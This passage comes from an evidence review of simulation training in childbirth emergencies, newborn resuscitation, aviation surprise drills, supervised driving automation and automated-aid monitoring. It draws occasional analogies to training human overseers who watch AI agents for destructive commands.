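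The trial's main outcome combined complications over the following year: injuries from shoulder dystocia, severe bleeding after birth, eclampsia (seizures linked to high blood pressure in pregnancy), brain injury from lack of oxygen, and low Apgar scores, which rate a newborn's condition from 0 to 10.

Among 28,657 women, the odds ratio for this combined outcome was 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.3. An odds ratio of 1.0 means no difference, and for rare events like these, 0.5 would mean about half as many. The interval is compatible with the training having cut complications by up to a fifth, but not by half.

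The odds of injury from shoulder dystocia did halve (odds ratio 0.50, interval 0.25 to 0.99). The interval only just excludes no effect, and a trial with many outcomes will sometimes produce such a result by chance. But anyone who knew the Bristol results would have expected this outcome in particular to improve.

Women in the trained units were also more likely to have invasive treatment for severe bleeding (odds ratio 2.2, interval 1.2 to 3.9). Papageorgiou and colleagues say that the Dutch researchers saw this as a change the course had encouraged, and left severe bleeding out of the combined outcome in a later cost analysis. The researchers may be right that more treatment was good, but the treatments included hysterectomy, and the trial did not show that women benefited. Some of the extra treatments may have been unnecessary, like an overseer's false stops.

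The Scottish trial, THISTLE, tested PROMPT itself in 12 units. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit eventually gets the training and only the starting date is random. According to the protocol, *THISTLE*, the units started in three groups of four, six months apart. The staggered start lets researchers compare units that have started with those still waiting, which helps separate the effect of training from changes over time. Each unit sent four clinicians on a two-day course, and they returned to train their colleagues.

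The primary outcome was the share of full-term babies with an Apgar score below 7 five minutes after birth. This was a reasonable choice because that share had roughly halved in Bristol, from 0.86% to 0.44%.

Papageorgiou and colleagues list the trial under "worsened outcomes". Among 87,204 births, low scores rose from 1.32% before training to 1.59% after it. That comparison, which on its own would suggest that the course had harmed babies, doesn't account for the trend over time. After the trial's researchers adjusted for the trend, the odds ratio was 0.79, with an interval of 0.63 to 1.01, which would suggest that the course had helped.

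That analysis used the dates on which units were supposed to start, but some started early, some started late and two never started. With the real dates, the odds ratio was 1.01 (interval 0.84 to 1.22). If PROMPT had been working, the second analysis should have shown a larger benefit, because it no longer counted untrained units as trained. Instead the benefit disappeared, so something else probably explains the 0.79. The second analysis could be biased, since the real starting dates weren't random, but it doesn't support the idea that the Scottish courses achieved anything like the improvement in Bristol. The University of Aberdeen lists a five-year follow-up as ongoing.

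Pooling the evidence has not settled whether the training improves outcomes. *The effects of obstetric emergency team training on patient outcome* found an odds ratio for brachial plexus injury of 0.47 (interval 0.33 to 0.68) in six non-randomised cohort studies and 1.30 (interval 0.39 to 4.33) in the only randomised trial. The trial's result is compatible with both the cohort result and a fourfold increase in the odds of injury. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, concludes that simulated team training probably reduces injuries after shoulder dystocia but may do little for Apgar scores or combined outcomes.

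Cochrane's conclusion seems about right. The Dutch trial and the per-birth figures from Bristol and Helsinki all suggest that drills prevent some of these injuries, but they do not suggest that a hospital can expect to match Bristol's results just by buying the course.

### Why the results differ

PROMPT's developers write in *Myths and realities of training in obstetric emergencies* (Draycott, Collins and colleagues, 2015) that some training has no benefit and that outcomes have sometimes got worse afterwards.

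Courses with the same name can have different content. Papageorgiou and colleagues report that Scottish units chose their own sessions and that several left out shoulder dystocia, so their drills couldn't have improved that skill. *The active components of effective training in obstetric emergencies* (Siassakos, Crofts and colleagues, 2009) argues that aviation-style team training doesn't improve births by itself, and that teamwork has to be part of clinical practice sessions. But the Dutch course concentrated on teamwork and seemed to help specifically with shoulder dystocia, so content can't be the whole explanation.

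Equipment may matter more here than in most medical simulation. Papageorgiou and colleagues describe a trial in which staff trained on either a high-fidelity or a simple mannequin. Afterwards, 94% of the high-fidelity group completed a simulated delivery, compared with 72% of the simple-mannequin group. The high-fidelity group also used less force. People do this task largely by feel, so a mannequin's resistance is part of its functional fidelity. The simple-mannequin group did better at calling for a paediatrician (47%, compared with 22%).

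Differences in training attendance may also explain the different results. If trained staff cause half as many injuries but handle only half of the births, total injuries fall by a quarter. Papageorgiou and colleagues associate good results with training at least 90% of staff every year. The Scottish researchers doubted that their units had managed this but couldn't measure it. The Dutch trial trained 471 people, or about 39 per unit. In the Australian state of Victoria, where about half of the staff took the course, low Apgar scores became less common at one minute after birth but not at five.

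However, low attendance does not seem to have been the main problem in Scotland, because results did not improve as more people took the course. Units that had been training for two years or more did no better than units in their first six months.

A broad outcome measure can also hide a real benefit. Suppose injuries from shoulder dystocia make up 5% of the complications in a combined measure. Halving them would reduce the total by only 2.5%, which a trial the size of the Dutch one could not detect. A company could similarly miss the benefit of a course that taught overseers to stop agents from deleting data if it judged the course by all customer complaints. The breadth of the measure doesn't explain the Scottish result, though. Apgar scores improved in Bristol, and THISTLE was large enough to detect a similar change.

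The remaining possible explanation is differences between the hospitals themselves. Bristol developed the course, and its staff had a strong reason to make it work. The *THISTLE* protocol gives as one reason for the trial that earlier evidence came from single hospitals that were enthusiastic early adopters. Siassakos and colleagues list features that successful programmes shared, including institutional incentives, training for all staff, and realistic mannequins. But they looked only at hospitals where outcomes had improved, so their list can't show whether hospitals without improvement had the same features.

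In *Understanding the Implementation of Obstetric Emergency Training*, Collins (2021) studied units with mixed success by interviewing staff and observing training in four of the Scottish ones. Supportive managers and a few committed organisers helped. The obstacles were mostly practical, such as staff who couldn't leave their work and programmes that depended on goodwill, but some people also saw taking part as risky. Smaller units started sooner, and their staff already had more positive attitudes to safety. The hospitals where drills seem to work best may therefore be those that would have improved anyway.

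Papageorgiou and colleagues estimate that staff time away from work makes up about 89% of PROMPT's cost in Bristol. A company that trains its overseers should expect something similar. Writing a good scenario may cost relatively little, but it will be harder to release nearly every overseer from normal work to practise it every year.

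## Newborn resuscitation: one-day courses and frequent practice

Most newborns start breathing by themselves or after someone dries and rubs them. If a baby still doesn't breathe, a midwife has to fit a mask over the baby's nose and mouth and squeeze a bag to push air into the lungs. Courses teach midwives to start this ventilation within the first minute after birth, known as the Golden Minute.

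A newborn who needs help breathing is easier to misjudge than a shoulder stuck during birth, because a limp, silent baby can look dead when prompt ventilation would revive it. Resuscitation therefore requires some of the noticing and interpreting that overseers do, as well as physical skill.

Helping Babies Breathe is a simulation course in newborn resuscitation for places with few trained staff and little equipment. The American Academy of Pediatrics developed it with international partners, and trainees practise on a cheap mannequin. Mduma (2021) reports in a doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Helping Babies Breathe implementation in a resource limited setting*, that more than 850,000 birth attendants in 80 countries have taken the course.

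### Better with the mannequin, but not with babies

Haydom Lutheran Hospital, in rural northern Tanzania, ran the one-day course in April 2010. Ersdal, Vossius and colleagues (2013), in *A one-day "Helping Babies Breathe" course*, tested staff on a simulator seven months later and also compared real births before and after the course. Mduma gives the results:

| | Before the course | After the course |
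|---|---|---|
| Staff who passed a simulated resuscitation | 18% | 74% |
| Real newborns whom staff rubbed to start their breathing | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| Midwives who felt confident about resuscitating a newborn | 74% | 19% |

Staff used suction and ventilation about as often as before. In Kirkpatrick's terms, the course produced learning but did not improve behaviour. Most of the studies in Cook and colleagues' review would have reported only the first row.

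Forgetting can't explain the failure, because the staff passed the simulator test seven months after the course. Low attendance may explain part of it. *Cost-Effectiveness of the “Helping Babies Breathe” Program in a Missionary Hospital* reports that only half of the birth attendants could attend and that nobody at the hospital learned to teach the course. But low attendance should have made the improvement smaller, not caused a decline. The drop in confidence might explain the decline better. Perhaps the course showed midwives how much they could get wrong, and they became more hesitant with real babies.

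Hole, Olmsted and colleagues (2011) found a similar result in *A Neonatal Resuscitation Curriculum in Malawi, Africa*. All 18 trainees improved after a resuscitation course, but newborn deaths stayed about the same, at 20.9 per 1,000 births before the course and 21.9 after.

### Fewer deaths across eight hospitals

Haydom was one of eight hospitals in Tanzania's pilot of Helping Babies Breathe, and the combined results for all eight look very different from Haydom's own. Msemo, Massawe and colleagues (2013), in *Newborn mortality and fresh stillbirth rates in Tanzania after helping babies breathe training*, compared 8,124 births before the programme with 78,500 after it. The relative risk of death within 24 hours was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.65). Perlman, Msemo and colleagues (2017), in *Designing and Implementing the Helping Babies Breathe Program in Tanzania*, reported that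 these deaths fell from 13.4 to 7.1 per 1,000 live births.

Fresh stillbirths, in which the baby appears to have died shortly before birth, also fell, from 19.0 to 14.4 per 1,000 births (relative risk 0.76, interval 0.64 to 0.90). Resuscitation can't help a baby who is already dead, so some of the decline probably came from staff reviving babies they would once have taken for dead. The decline also rules out the possibility that the main result came from staff starting to record early deaths as stillbirths, since that would have raised the number of stillbirths.

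The pilot had no comparison hospitals, though, and Mduma says that each site collected only two months of data before the course. It also didn't test one day of training alone, since refresher practice continued after the course, according to *Successful implementation of Helping Babies Survive and Helping Mothers Survive programs*. Perlman and colleagues credit a senior official who took charge of the programme, a midwife given responsibility at each site, new equipment and twice-yearly reviews of the data. The pilot is good evidence that a national campaign of newborn resuscitation can save many babies, but it gives little indication of how much a single course contributes.

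### A few minutes a week

Haydom tried again in February 2011. A national instructor trained five local midwives as trainers, and they repeated the one-day course for their colleagues. Staff then had to practise for three to five minutes every week on a mannequin in the middle of the labour ward. There was also a 40-minute session each month. The hospital gave staff regular feedback on how many babies survived and reviewed cases in which a seemingly dead baby recovered.

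Mduma, Ersdal and colleagues (2015), in *Frequent brief on-site simulation training and reduction in 24-h neonatal mortality*, compared the year after the training was introduced with the year before. Deaths within 24 hours fell from 11.1 to 7.2 per 1,000 (from 54 babies to 34). The relative risk was 0.64, with a confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.98. With a couple more deaths in the second year, the result would not have been statistically significant.

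The "before" year began only two months before the original course, so most of it came after the one-day training. The study is therefore close to a comparison of a single course with frequent practice. However, the second attempt also added local trainers, feedback and case reviews. Its weekly practice and monthly sessions add up to about 11 or 12 hours a year per midwife, on top of the repeated course. The benefit may have come from the extra hours as much as from spreading them out.

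The changes in how staff treated newborns are harder to interpret. They rubbed more babies (16.3%, up from 14.5%) and suctioned more (15.8%, up from 13.0%), but ventilated fewer (5.9%, down from 7.3%). Mduma suggests that early rubbing got babies breathing before they needed ventilation. But Vadla (2023), in *Increase in newborns ventilated within the first minute of life*, describes another programme of simulation and quality improvement as a success partly because ventilation rose, from 8.5% to 12.9%. Either change could be an improvement, depending on which babies needed ventilation. A company that counts how often its overseers stop an agent will have the same difficulty, because the count doesn't separate correct stops from mistaken ones.

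Training can change behaviour in ways that aren't good for the babies, and the increase in suction may be an example. *Air, Air, Air* describes excessive suction as an ingrained habit among midwives that delays ventilation, and a later edition of Helping Babies Breathe recommends suction only when something seems to be blocking the airway.

The death rate among ventilated babies, which fell from 12.6% to 8.8%, is more informative. If rubbing had already revived the mildest cases, the babies who still needed ventilation were probably sicker than before, which makes the fall more impressive.

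Mduma estimates that about 150 more babies survived over six years than would have at the earlier death rate, or 250 after adjusting for an increase in risky births. Caesareans roughly doubled over the same period, from 11.5% to 23.5% of births. The adjustment didn't include such changes in care, so they could explain some of the improvement. Survival tended to dip when experienced midwives left and recover once their replacements had joined the weekly practice. In Vadla's study, ventilation fell back to 10.6% in the first year after the programme ended and 9.4% in the second.

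### Safer Births

A much larger programme, the Safer Births Bundle of Care, took this approach to 30 Tanzanian health facilities with many deaths. *Outcomes of a Program to Reduce Birth-Related Mortality in Tanzania* (Kamala, Ersdal and Moshiro, 2025, *New England Journal of Medicine*) evaluated it over three years with 281,165 mothers and 277,734 babies. The study was a randomised stepped-wedge trial, like the Scottish trial of childbirth drills.

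Staff practised often in their own wards, with help from trained local facilitators, and used their facility's data to decide what to work on. They also got new equipment. *Healthcare Workers’ Perceptions on the “SaferBirths Bundle of Care”* lists a monitor for the baby's heartbeat during labour, a meter that shows a newborn's heart rate within three seconds, a new bag and mask, and better mannequins.

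The table gives the main results. The figures for mothers come from 2 Minute Medicine's *Safer Births Bundle of Care reduces perinatal mortality in Tanzania*.

| | Before | After | Adjusted relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stillbirths during labour and newborn deaths within 24 hours, per 1,000 births | 15.3 | 12.5 | 0.82 (0.73 to 0.92) |
| Stillbirths during labour alone | 8.6 | 8.7 | 1.01 (0.87 to 1.17) |
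| Newborn deaths within 24 hours alone | 6.4 | 3.9 | 0.61 (0.49 to 0.77) |
| Mothers' deaths in hospital within a week, per 100,000 births | 240 | 60 | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.46) |

The study's primary outcome, shown in the first row, improved by 18%. The programme's funder, the Global Financing Facility, leads its *New Study* (2025) with larger figures, a 75% cut in mothers' deaths and a 40% cut in early newborn deaths. The figure for mothers needs some caution. *“Safer Births Bundle of Care” Implementation and Perinatal Impact at 30 Hospitals in Tanzania* (Ersdal, Mdoe and colleagues, 2023) reports that the researchers had expected a 10% reduction, and 2 Minute Medicine notes that the baseline period was short and the data on secondary outcomes were incomplete.

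Results also varied widely between regions. Deaths counted in the primary outcome rose by 49% in Mwanza and did not change in Tabora, so they must have fallen steeply in at least one of the other three regions. Some facilities may have failed to report every death, and the rise in Mwanza could partly reflect better records. Still, a hospital that adopts the programme can't count on the average result.

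The study can't show how much of the improvement came from simulation, because facilities got the practice along with the rest of the package, including equipment and data. To separate the effects, the study would have needed some facilities that got the equipment and data without the practice.

Mduma reports that earlier trials at Haydom of heartbeat monitors and of the new bag and mask found no significant difference in babies' outcomes, so the devices may do little by themselves. Better monitoring during labour should also have prevented stillbirths, but stillbirths did not fall. The improvement came after birth, when resuscitation matters. However, the newborn heart meter and the data reviews could also have improved resuscitation.

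Another analysis, *Frequency of team simulation and reduction in maternal deaths*, found fewer deaths among mothers in the month after facilities held more simulations. Practice may have helped, but wards may also practise more when they have enough staff, and having enough staff would itself save lives. Facilities were also improving in other ways. Ifakara Health Institute's *QUALITY CARE* (2026) reports that a measure of their readiness to provide care rose from 68% to 84% between 2020 and 2023.

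Simulation probably contributed to the 39% fall in newborn deaths in these facilities, but any estimate of its share would be a guess. The full 39% is best treated as a rough upper limit on the effect of practice alone.

### How fast unused skills fade

People lose skills they don't use. The best general estimate comes from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Without use, accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations a month, and people lost half of their gain from training after about six and a half months. Speed lasted longer, with half of the gain lost after about 13 months. Someone who hasn't practised for a year may therefore still act fairly quickly but make more mistakes, which would be bad in an overseer with access to a production system.

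These are averages, and skills can fade much faster. *Structured on-the-job training to improve retention of newborn resuscitation skills* (Drake, Bishanga and colleagues, 2019) reports test scores for 3,592 staff in Tanzania's national programme. Their average score fell from 80.5% immediately after the one-day course to 70.7% four to six weeks later.

The midwives at Haydom kept their simulator skills for longer, perhaps because they used them on real babies. The hospital had about 35 midwives, and staff ventilated 357 babies in the year before weekly practice began, about ten per midwife. An overseer may go several years without seeing an agent do serious damage, so the estimates for unused skills are probably a better guide to how long an overseer's skills would last.

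Short refreshers seem to slow the loss of skill. In a randomised trial of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) training, *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019), participants practised on a mannequin every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months, in two-minute bouts with feedback and coaching. *Personalized training schedules* describes a trial of the same design with 167 nurses, in which those who practised monthly had significantly better skills than the other groups. However, these results, like those in the first row of the Haydom table, were measured on a mannequin.

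Telling people to practise is not enough. Staff in the Tanzanian programme took mannequins back to their workplaces and promised to use them, but visiting supervisors found many still in their packaging. The programme then wrote a 13-page guide to two practice scenarios and gave a local "champion", usually the head of the labour ward, an extra day of training. Champions looked for gaps in their colleagues' skills, organised practice sessions of 10 to 15 minutes and kept a record of them.

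Among the 4,799 staff who trained under the new system, the average score fell from 81.3% to 77.6% over the same four to six weeks, a loss of 3.7 points instead of 9.8. The two groups came from different regions and trained in different years, so the system may not explain the whole difference. Ventilation scores held steady under the new system, but scores for rubbing the baby, the simpler step that comes first, dropped from 70.3% to 60.0%. A company that wants its overseers to rehearse stopping an agent should probably put the exercise on the work schedule, make someone responsible for running it, and include the easy steps.

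## Pilots and drivers: rehearsed failures that arrive unannounced

The European Union requires airline pilots to spend 48 hours in a realistic simulator every three years, according to *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026). This training maintains skills that most pilots hardly ever need in flight.

Pilots in training usually know which failures are coming. AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, lists engine failures during take-off, approaches on one engine and recoveries from wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) among the traditional exercises. An airline pilot writing in Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* describes a "stall series" that became so predictable that everyone could fly it well.

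That series also taught pilots the wrong response to a stall. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The pilot has to push the nose down, which usually means losing altitude. But older simulators couldn't reproduce a real stall, so pilots had to practise responding to the stall warning instead, without losing altitude. In 2009, the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 pulled back on the controls during an unexpected stall, and the aircraft crashed in New York State, as *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* recounts. One crash can't show that the drills were to blame, but they might encourage pilots to make that kind of mistake.

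The choice of failures can also be too narrow. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2* found 175 cases in a NASA database of incident reports in which a business jet abandoned its take-off at high speed. Engine trouble caused only two of them. Yet pilots rehearse engine failure again and again, according to *Handling Surprises In The Real World*, and it is an easier decision than a burst tyre. A company could make the same mistake by basing every exercise for its overseers on a deleted database because that is the best-known kind of incident.

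### Eighteen pilots and emergencies they already knew

In a 2013 paper, NASA research psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested how well these drills prepare pilots for emergencies. A later press release, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), summarises the study. In a realistic simulator, 18 working Boeing 747 pilots faced the kinds of emergency they had practised. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies happened as they had in training, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies happened in unfamiliar ways. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) reports that they also took longer to respond in the unfamiliar cases.

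The pilots knew the procedures, since they had just carried them out. Geven's explanation was that ordinary drills don't give pilots practice at recognizing the many forms an emergency can take. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail doesn't need to notice or interpret anything, so the drill mostly practices the response.

However, the emergencies in the experiment were not only less expected but also looked different, and some may have been harder to identify. Landman and colleagues also point out that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised. The results are good evidence that a perfect score in a familiar drill can overstate how ready someone is, but they don't show how much of the difference came from surprise.

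### Why a known procedure becomes harder to use

Landman and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of surprise by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice. The pilots first learned the recovery procedure and practised it in a simulator. In one test, the researchers told them a stall would occur when they crossed a landmark. In the other, they let the pilots believe that the stall exercises were over and a new experiment, about illusions of movement, had begun. As the stall started, the researchers asked the pilot to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle, which drew their eyes away from the instruments. Half the pilots had the surprise test first.

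The researchers then checked four parts of the recovery, such as whether the pilot pushed the nose down before levelling the wings. Fourteen pilots got fewer of the four right when the stall surprised them, six got the same number right, and none did better. All of them still recovered without a dramatic loss of altitude. Pilots may have done worse partly because they were looking away, since only the surprise test included the sickness question. But real emergencies also happen while people are busy with something else, and pilots in the experiment called the distraction realistic.

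The researchers' explanation relies on the psychological concept of a frame, a mental structure that groups related knowledge and procedures. People interpret new information using whichever frame is active. A pilot who expects a stall has the right frame and its procedure ready. A pilot who thinks the task is to report odd sensations first has to realise that the current frame no longer fits and then find another, which takes effort and can be harder under stress. One pilot said afterwards that he'd had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch".

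Startle is a separate reaction, the body's response to something sudden, intense or threatening. It starts with a reflex, such as a blink or a flinch, within about a tenth of a second. If the threat continues, the heart speeds up and stress hormones follow. Loud thunder in a forecast storm can startle a pilot without being much of a surprise. A pilot can also be surprised, but not startled, by an instrument that fails slowly.

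Recent evidence suggests that startle may do more immediate damage to thinking than surprise does. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, had 26 pilots fly eight simulator scenarios, including a lightning strike and heavy cargo breaking loose. While flying, the pilots heard a series of numbers and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Higher startle ratings were associated with slower responses, but the researchers found no significant association for surprise.

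That result neither supports nor refutes the idea that surprise uses up mental effort. In five of the eight scenarios, the pilot could keep flying without responding to the event. For example, a pilot whose main display went blank could use the backup display and never work out what had happened. The number task also measured general speed of thinking, so a pilot could do it quickly while completely misunderstanding what the aircraft was doing.

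An overseer reading an agent's log will seldom be startled, and seems more likely to misunderstand what the agent is doing. An overseer who believes the agent is clearing out test files may mistake a command that deletes customer records for part of that work. Alarms and time pressure would make an exercise more frightening, but they wouldn't necessarily give the overseer practice at noticing that the situation has changed.

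### Half an hour of unpredictable practice

European rules now call for airline training to deal with surprise and startle. In 2018, several researchers from the stall experiment published a test of one way to do so, making the practice less predictable.

Twenty airline pilots spent about half an hour controlling a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, a type mostly unfamiliar to them. Each flew 14 short runs in which an engine or the rudder failed. For ten pilots, the researchers announced what would fail, gave instructions in advance and grouped similar failures together. For the other ten, they mixed the failures and varied the timing, the side affected and the wind. These pilots knew only that something would go wrong. Their runs came in pairs, and after the first run of each pair, the researchers told them what had failed and how to respond.

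Everyone then took two surprise tests. In the main one, the right engine slowly lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised both problems, but not how to land with them. At low speed, the controls could no longer counteract the uneven thrust, so adding power at the wrong moment could roll the aircraft over. The other test involved a faulty airspeed reading, which was unrelated to the practice.

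| | Predictable practice | Unpredictable, varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway in the main test | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time to name the engine failure | 20.5 seconds | 22.0 seconds |
| Average time to name the rudder failure | 24.1 seconds | 10.9 seconds |
| Average time to name the faulty airspeed reading | 136 seconds | 118 seconds |

The difference in landings is very large for two groups that practised for the same length of time. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air, and the researchers had to stop the simulation. The groups did equally well on a separate test of manual flying, so the varied practice doesn't seem to have simply improved their handling of the controls. Three pilots in the varied group had lost some control during practice, which may have taught them about the danger in the main test, but the difference remained statistically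 significant when they were excluded.

None of the differences in naming times was statistically significant, and the rudder figures cover only the 12 pilots who named the problem correctly. The experiment therefore shows that variety helped pilots understand and handle a failure, but not that it helped them notice one sooner.

Another limit is that unpredictable practice may not teach a general skill of coping with surprises, since the varied group did no better on the airspeed test. With ten pilots in each group, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit, but the simplest reading is that these pilots learned how uneven thrust works and could apply that knowledge in a new situation. Similarly, an overseer who had seen many versions of a destructive command might get better at spotting destructive commands but no better at spotting an agent that sends confidential data to the wrong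 person, so a course would have to cover both.

The main test also took place soon after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would have lasted until the pilots' next simulator session.

Varied practice can look worse during training. The pilots in that group took longer to identify failures in the exercises because nobody had told them what the failures were. A company that compared two courses by how smoothly trainees completed the exercises might well choose the one that prepared them less.

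Surprise training could also teach a general routine for the first moments after something unexpected. *Startle Effect Management* (2018), a report by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), describes one that the centre developed with the airline KLM. Forty KLM pilots learned it within the time available for normal recurrent training. In later simulator tests, those who applied it collected information more effectively after an unexpected event. Classroom teaching combined with simulator coaching worked better than classroom teaching alone.

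The pilots were volunteers, and NLR concluded that they would need more repetition for the training to stay effective. Still, a routine that makes people gather information before acting might help with failures that no course has covered. Such a routine could become more important over time. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, expect surprising events to become rarer and more individual as automation improves, and argue that nobody will be able to write a checklist for every state an advanced aircraft can get into.

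### Counting the hours a simulator saves

Flight instructors have a standard way to express how much real practice a simulator replaces, called the transfer effectiveness ratio:

ratio = (control group's real practice time − trained group's real practice time) ÷ trained group's simulator time

Suppose student pilots normally need 20 hours in an aircraft to learn to land using only their instruments. Another group spends 10 hours in a simulator first, then needs 14 hours in the aircraft. The ratio is (20 − 14) ÷ 10, or 0.6, so each simulator hour saves 36 minutes of flying. The simulator saves money if an hour in it costs less than 60% of an hour in the aircraft.

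The ratio can fall as training gets longer. If 20 simulator hours reduced the flying time to 12 hours, the overall ratio would be 0.4, and the second 10 hours would have saved only 2 hours of flying. A school could use the saving from those extra hours to decide when to stop simulator training.

This works for skills that people can practise for real until they are good enough, but not for rare failures, because nobody learns to handle them that way. An overseer who met one serious agent failure a year would need ten years to meet ten, and by then the agents would have changed completely. Neither of the practice times at the top of the formula could be measured. A company could plant failures to create more opportunities, but each one would also train the control group.

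Even where someone could calculate the ratio, it might favour the wrong course. The ratio depends on how quickly people reach a chosen standard, and if that standard is a familiar drill, predictable training will do very well. Casner's pilots would have met that standard without further practice. For rare failures, it is more useful to compare how people with different training perform when the same failure arrives unannounced.

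### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

A driver supervising a partly automated car is in some ways more like an agent's overseer than a pilot in an emergency drill is. In this kind of automation, called Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, almost always correctly, and the driver has to watch for mistakes.

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied 106 drivers in three experiments on a test track. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, describe two of these experiments, with 76 drivers, in more detail. The drivers supervised a Volvo that seemed to drive itself, an impression that a safety driver in the back seat helped create. For 30 minutes it followed another car without trouble. Then the car in front suddenly moved out of the lane, revealing either a garbage bag or a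 stationary dummy car about 60 metres ahead. The Volvo did not brake or warn the driver, who had about three seconds to act.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28%, crashed while looking at the object.

All 76 drivers had received instructions about the system's limits. Sixteen got them in writing, and the other 60 had more detailed classroom training. The instructions told drivers to intervene whenever necessary and gave an object in the lane as an example of when they might need to. During the drive, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road. Some drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, but they crashed about as often as the others.

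Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Half an hour of watching the car drive well seems to have influenced them more than being told what it couldn't do. They failed at interpreting the situation and deciding to act, and a camera pointed at their eyes cannot check either step. A rule that overseers must scroll through every command before approving it would have the same weakness.

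The study had no group without instructions for comparison, so the classroom training may still have prevented some crashes. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but the researchers asked about trust after the event. Someone who has just driven into a garbage bag may be more inclined to say they trusted the car, because that explains what they did. Drivers on a test track may also have felt sure that nobody would let them hit anything dangerous.

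Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, drivers took their first evasive action later when the car was driving than when they were driving themselves, and had less time left before a collision. There was little sign that they were slower to look at the hazard, so the delay apparently came between seeing it and acting.

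### Practising the takeover

Other research on driver training concerns Level 3 automation, which lets drivers stop watching the road but requires them to take over when the car signals. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 520 takeovers in which the average time was 2.72 seconds. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so the overall average is a poor guide to any particular situation. An overseer who has to read back through an agent's log to understand the problem will probably be at the slow end of that range or beyond it.

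Practice seems to help drivers take over. *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China* cites simulator experiments by Payre in which training improved people's ability to resume manual control. In a 2026 experiment on Level 3 driving, training also made takeovers quicker and smoother. The researchers thought the improvement came more from skill with the procedure than from any change in drivers' trust in the car.

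That result would help someone who needs to find the brake quickly, but it would have done little for the drivers who hit the garbage bag. They could have steered around it if they had realised they needed to. A takeover request alerts the driver to a problem, much as an announced drill does for a pilot, so practice with requests mostly trains the response.

A request to take over can be very effective. In later experiments at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, some drivers used a more automated system that asked them to take over before they reached the same kind of obstacle, and none of them crashed. The request may not explain the whole difference, because these drivers had a different role from those supervising a Level 2 car. Still, a company that can build a reliable alert for a dangerous agent action should probably do so before paying to teach people to spot the action unaided.

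Overseers are needed most when automation fails without triggering an alert. Practising with takeover requests won't prepare people for these failures. Trainees would have to experience them, as operators have in laboratory studies of failure exposure.

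## Operators who see their automation fail in training

The closest tests of failure exposure come from the Berlin Institute of Technology. In the 2000s, the psychologist Dietrich Manzey and several colleagues began putting engineering students in charge of the air supply of a simulated spacecraft, with an automated aid that was nearly always right. Some students saw the aid fail early on, while the others were only told that it might.

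### The spacecraft task

In the simulation, AutoCAMS, five subsystems keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within set limits until a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. The aid then raises an alarm, displays a diagnosis and recommends a repair, and the student decides whether to go ahead. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which someone has to keep the damaged subsystem steady. If the diagnosis was wrong, the fault remains afterward.

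Students can check the aid against the raw data, which include tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent conditions. Each reading stays hidden until the student clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the computer's record of clicks shows what each person looked at and when. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) explain in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that two to four readings are enough to verify most diagnoses. For the hardest faults, the student also has to change something in the system and see how it responds.

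Students also have to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears. These two side jobs compete for the attention students need for checking.

An agent's overseer also works with a machine that is usually right and can check the evidence with a click. But the spacecraft is much easier to understand. Only a handful of things can go wrong with it, and a bad repair shows up in about a minute. The students also spent about four hours learning to find and fix faults before they used the aid. Seeing the aid fail could therefore change whether they used a skill they already had. It might do much less for an overseer who can't recognize a bad database command when looking at it.

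### Missed alarms in training

In an early experiment with 24 participants, the Berlin group used wrong diagnoses as the training failures. Participants who had seen these failures later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, although some were still complacent. About 21% of all participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test.

An early analysis also showed that seeing wrong diagnoses did not make people check the spacecraft more while the aid was silent. They became warier of what the aid displayed but still relied on it to raise the alarm.

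In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey reversed the set-up to test whether this pattern was real. They told all 24 students that the aid could fail and asked them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid then missed two of the ten faults in training. These students recorded every fault they found, and the experimenter reviewed their results with them after each 20-minute unit, so they couldn't overlook the misses. For the other half, the aid detected all ten faults. In both groups, every diagnosis the aid gave in training was correct.

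The test came later the same day, lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth. The researchers left out one student who had not followed the instructions.

| | Warned only | Warned, and saw misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid showed no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
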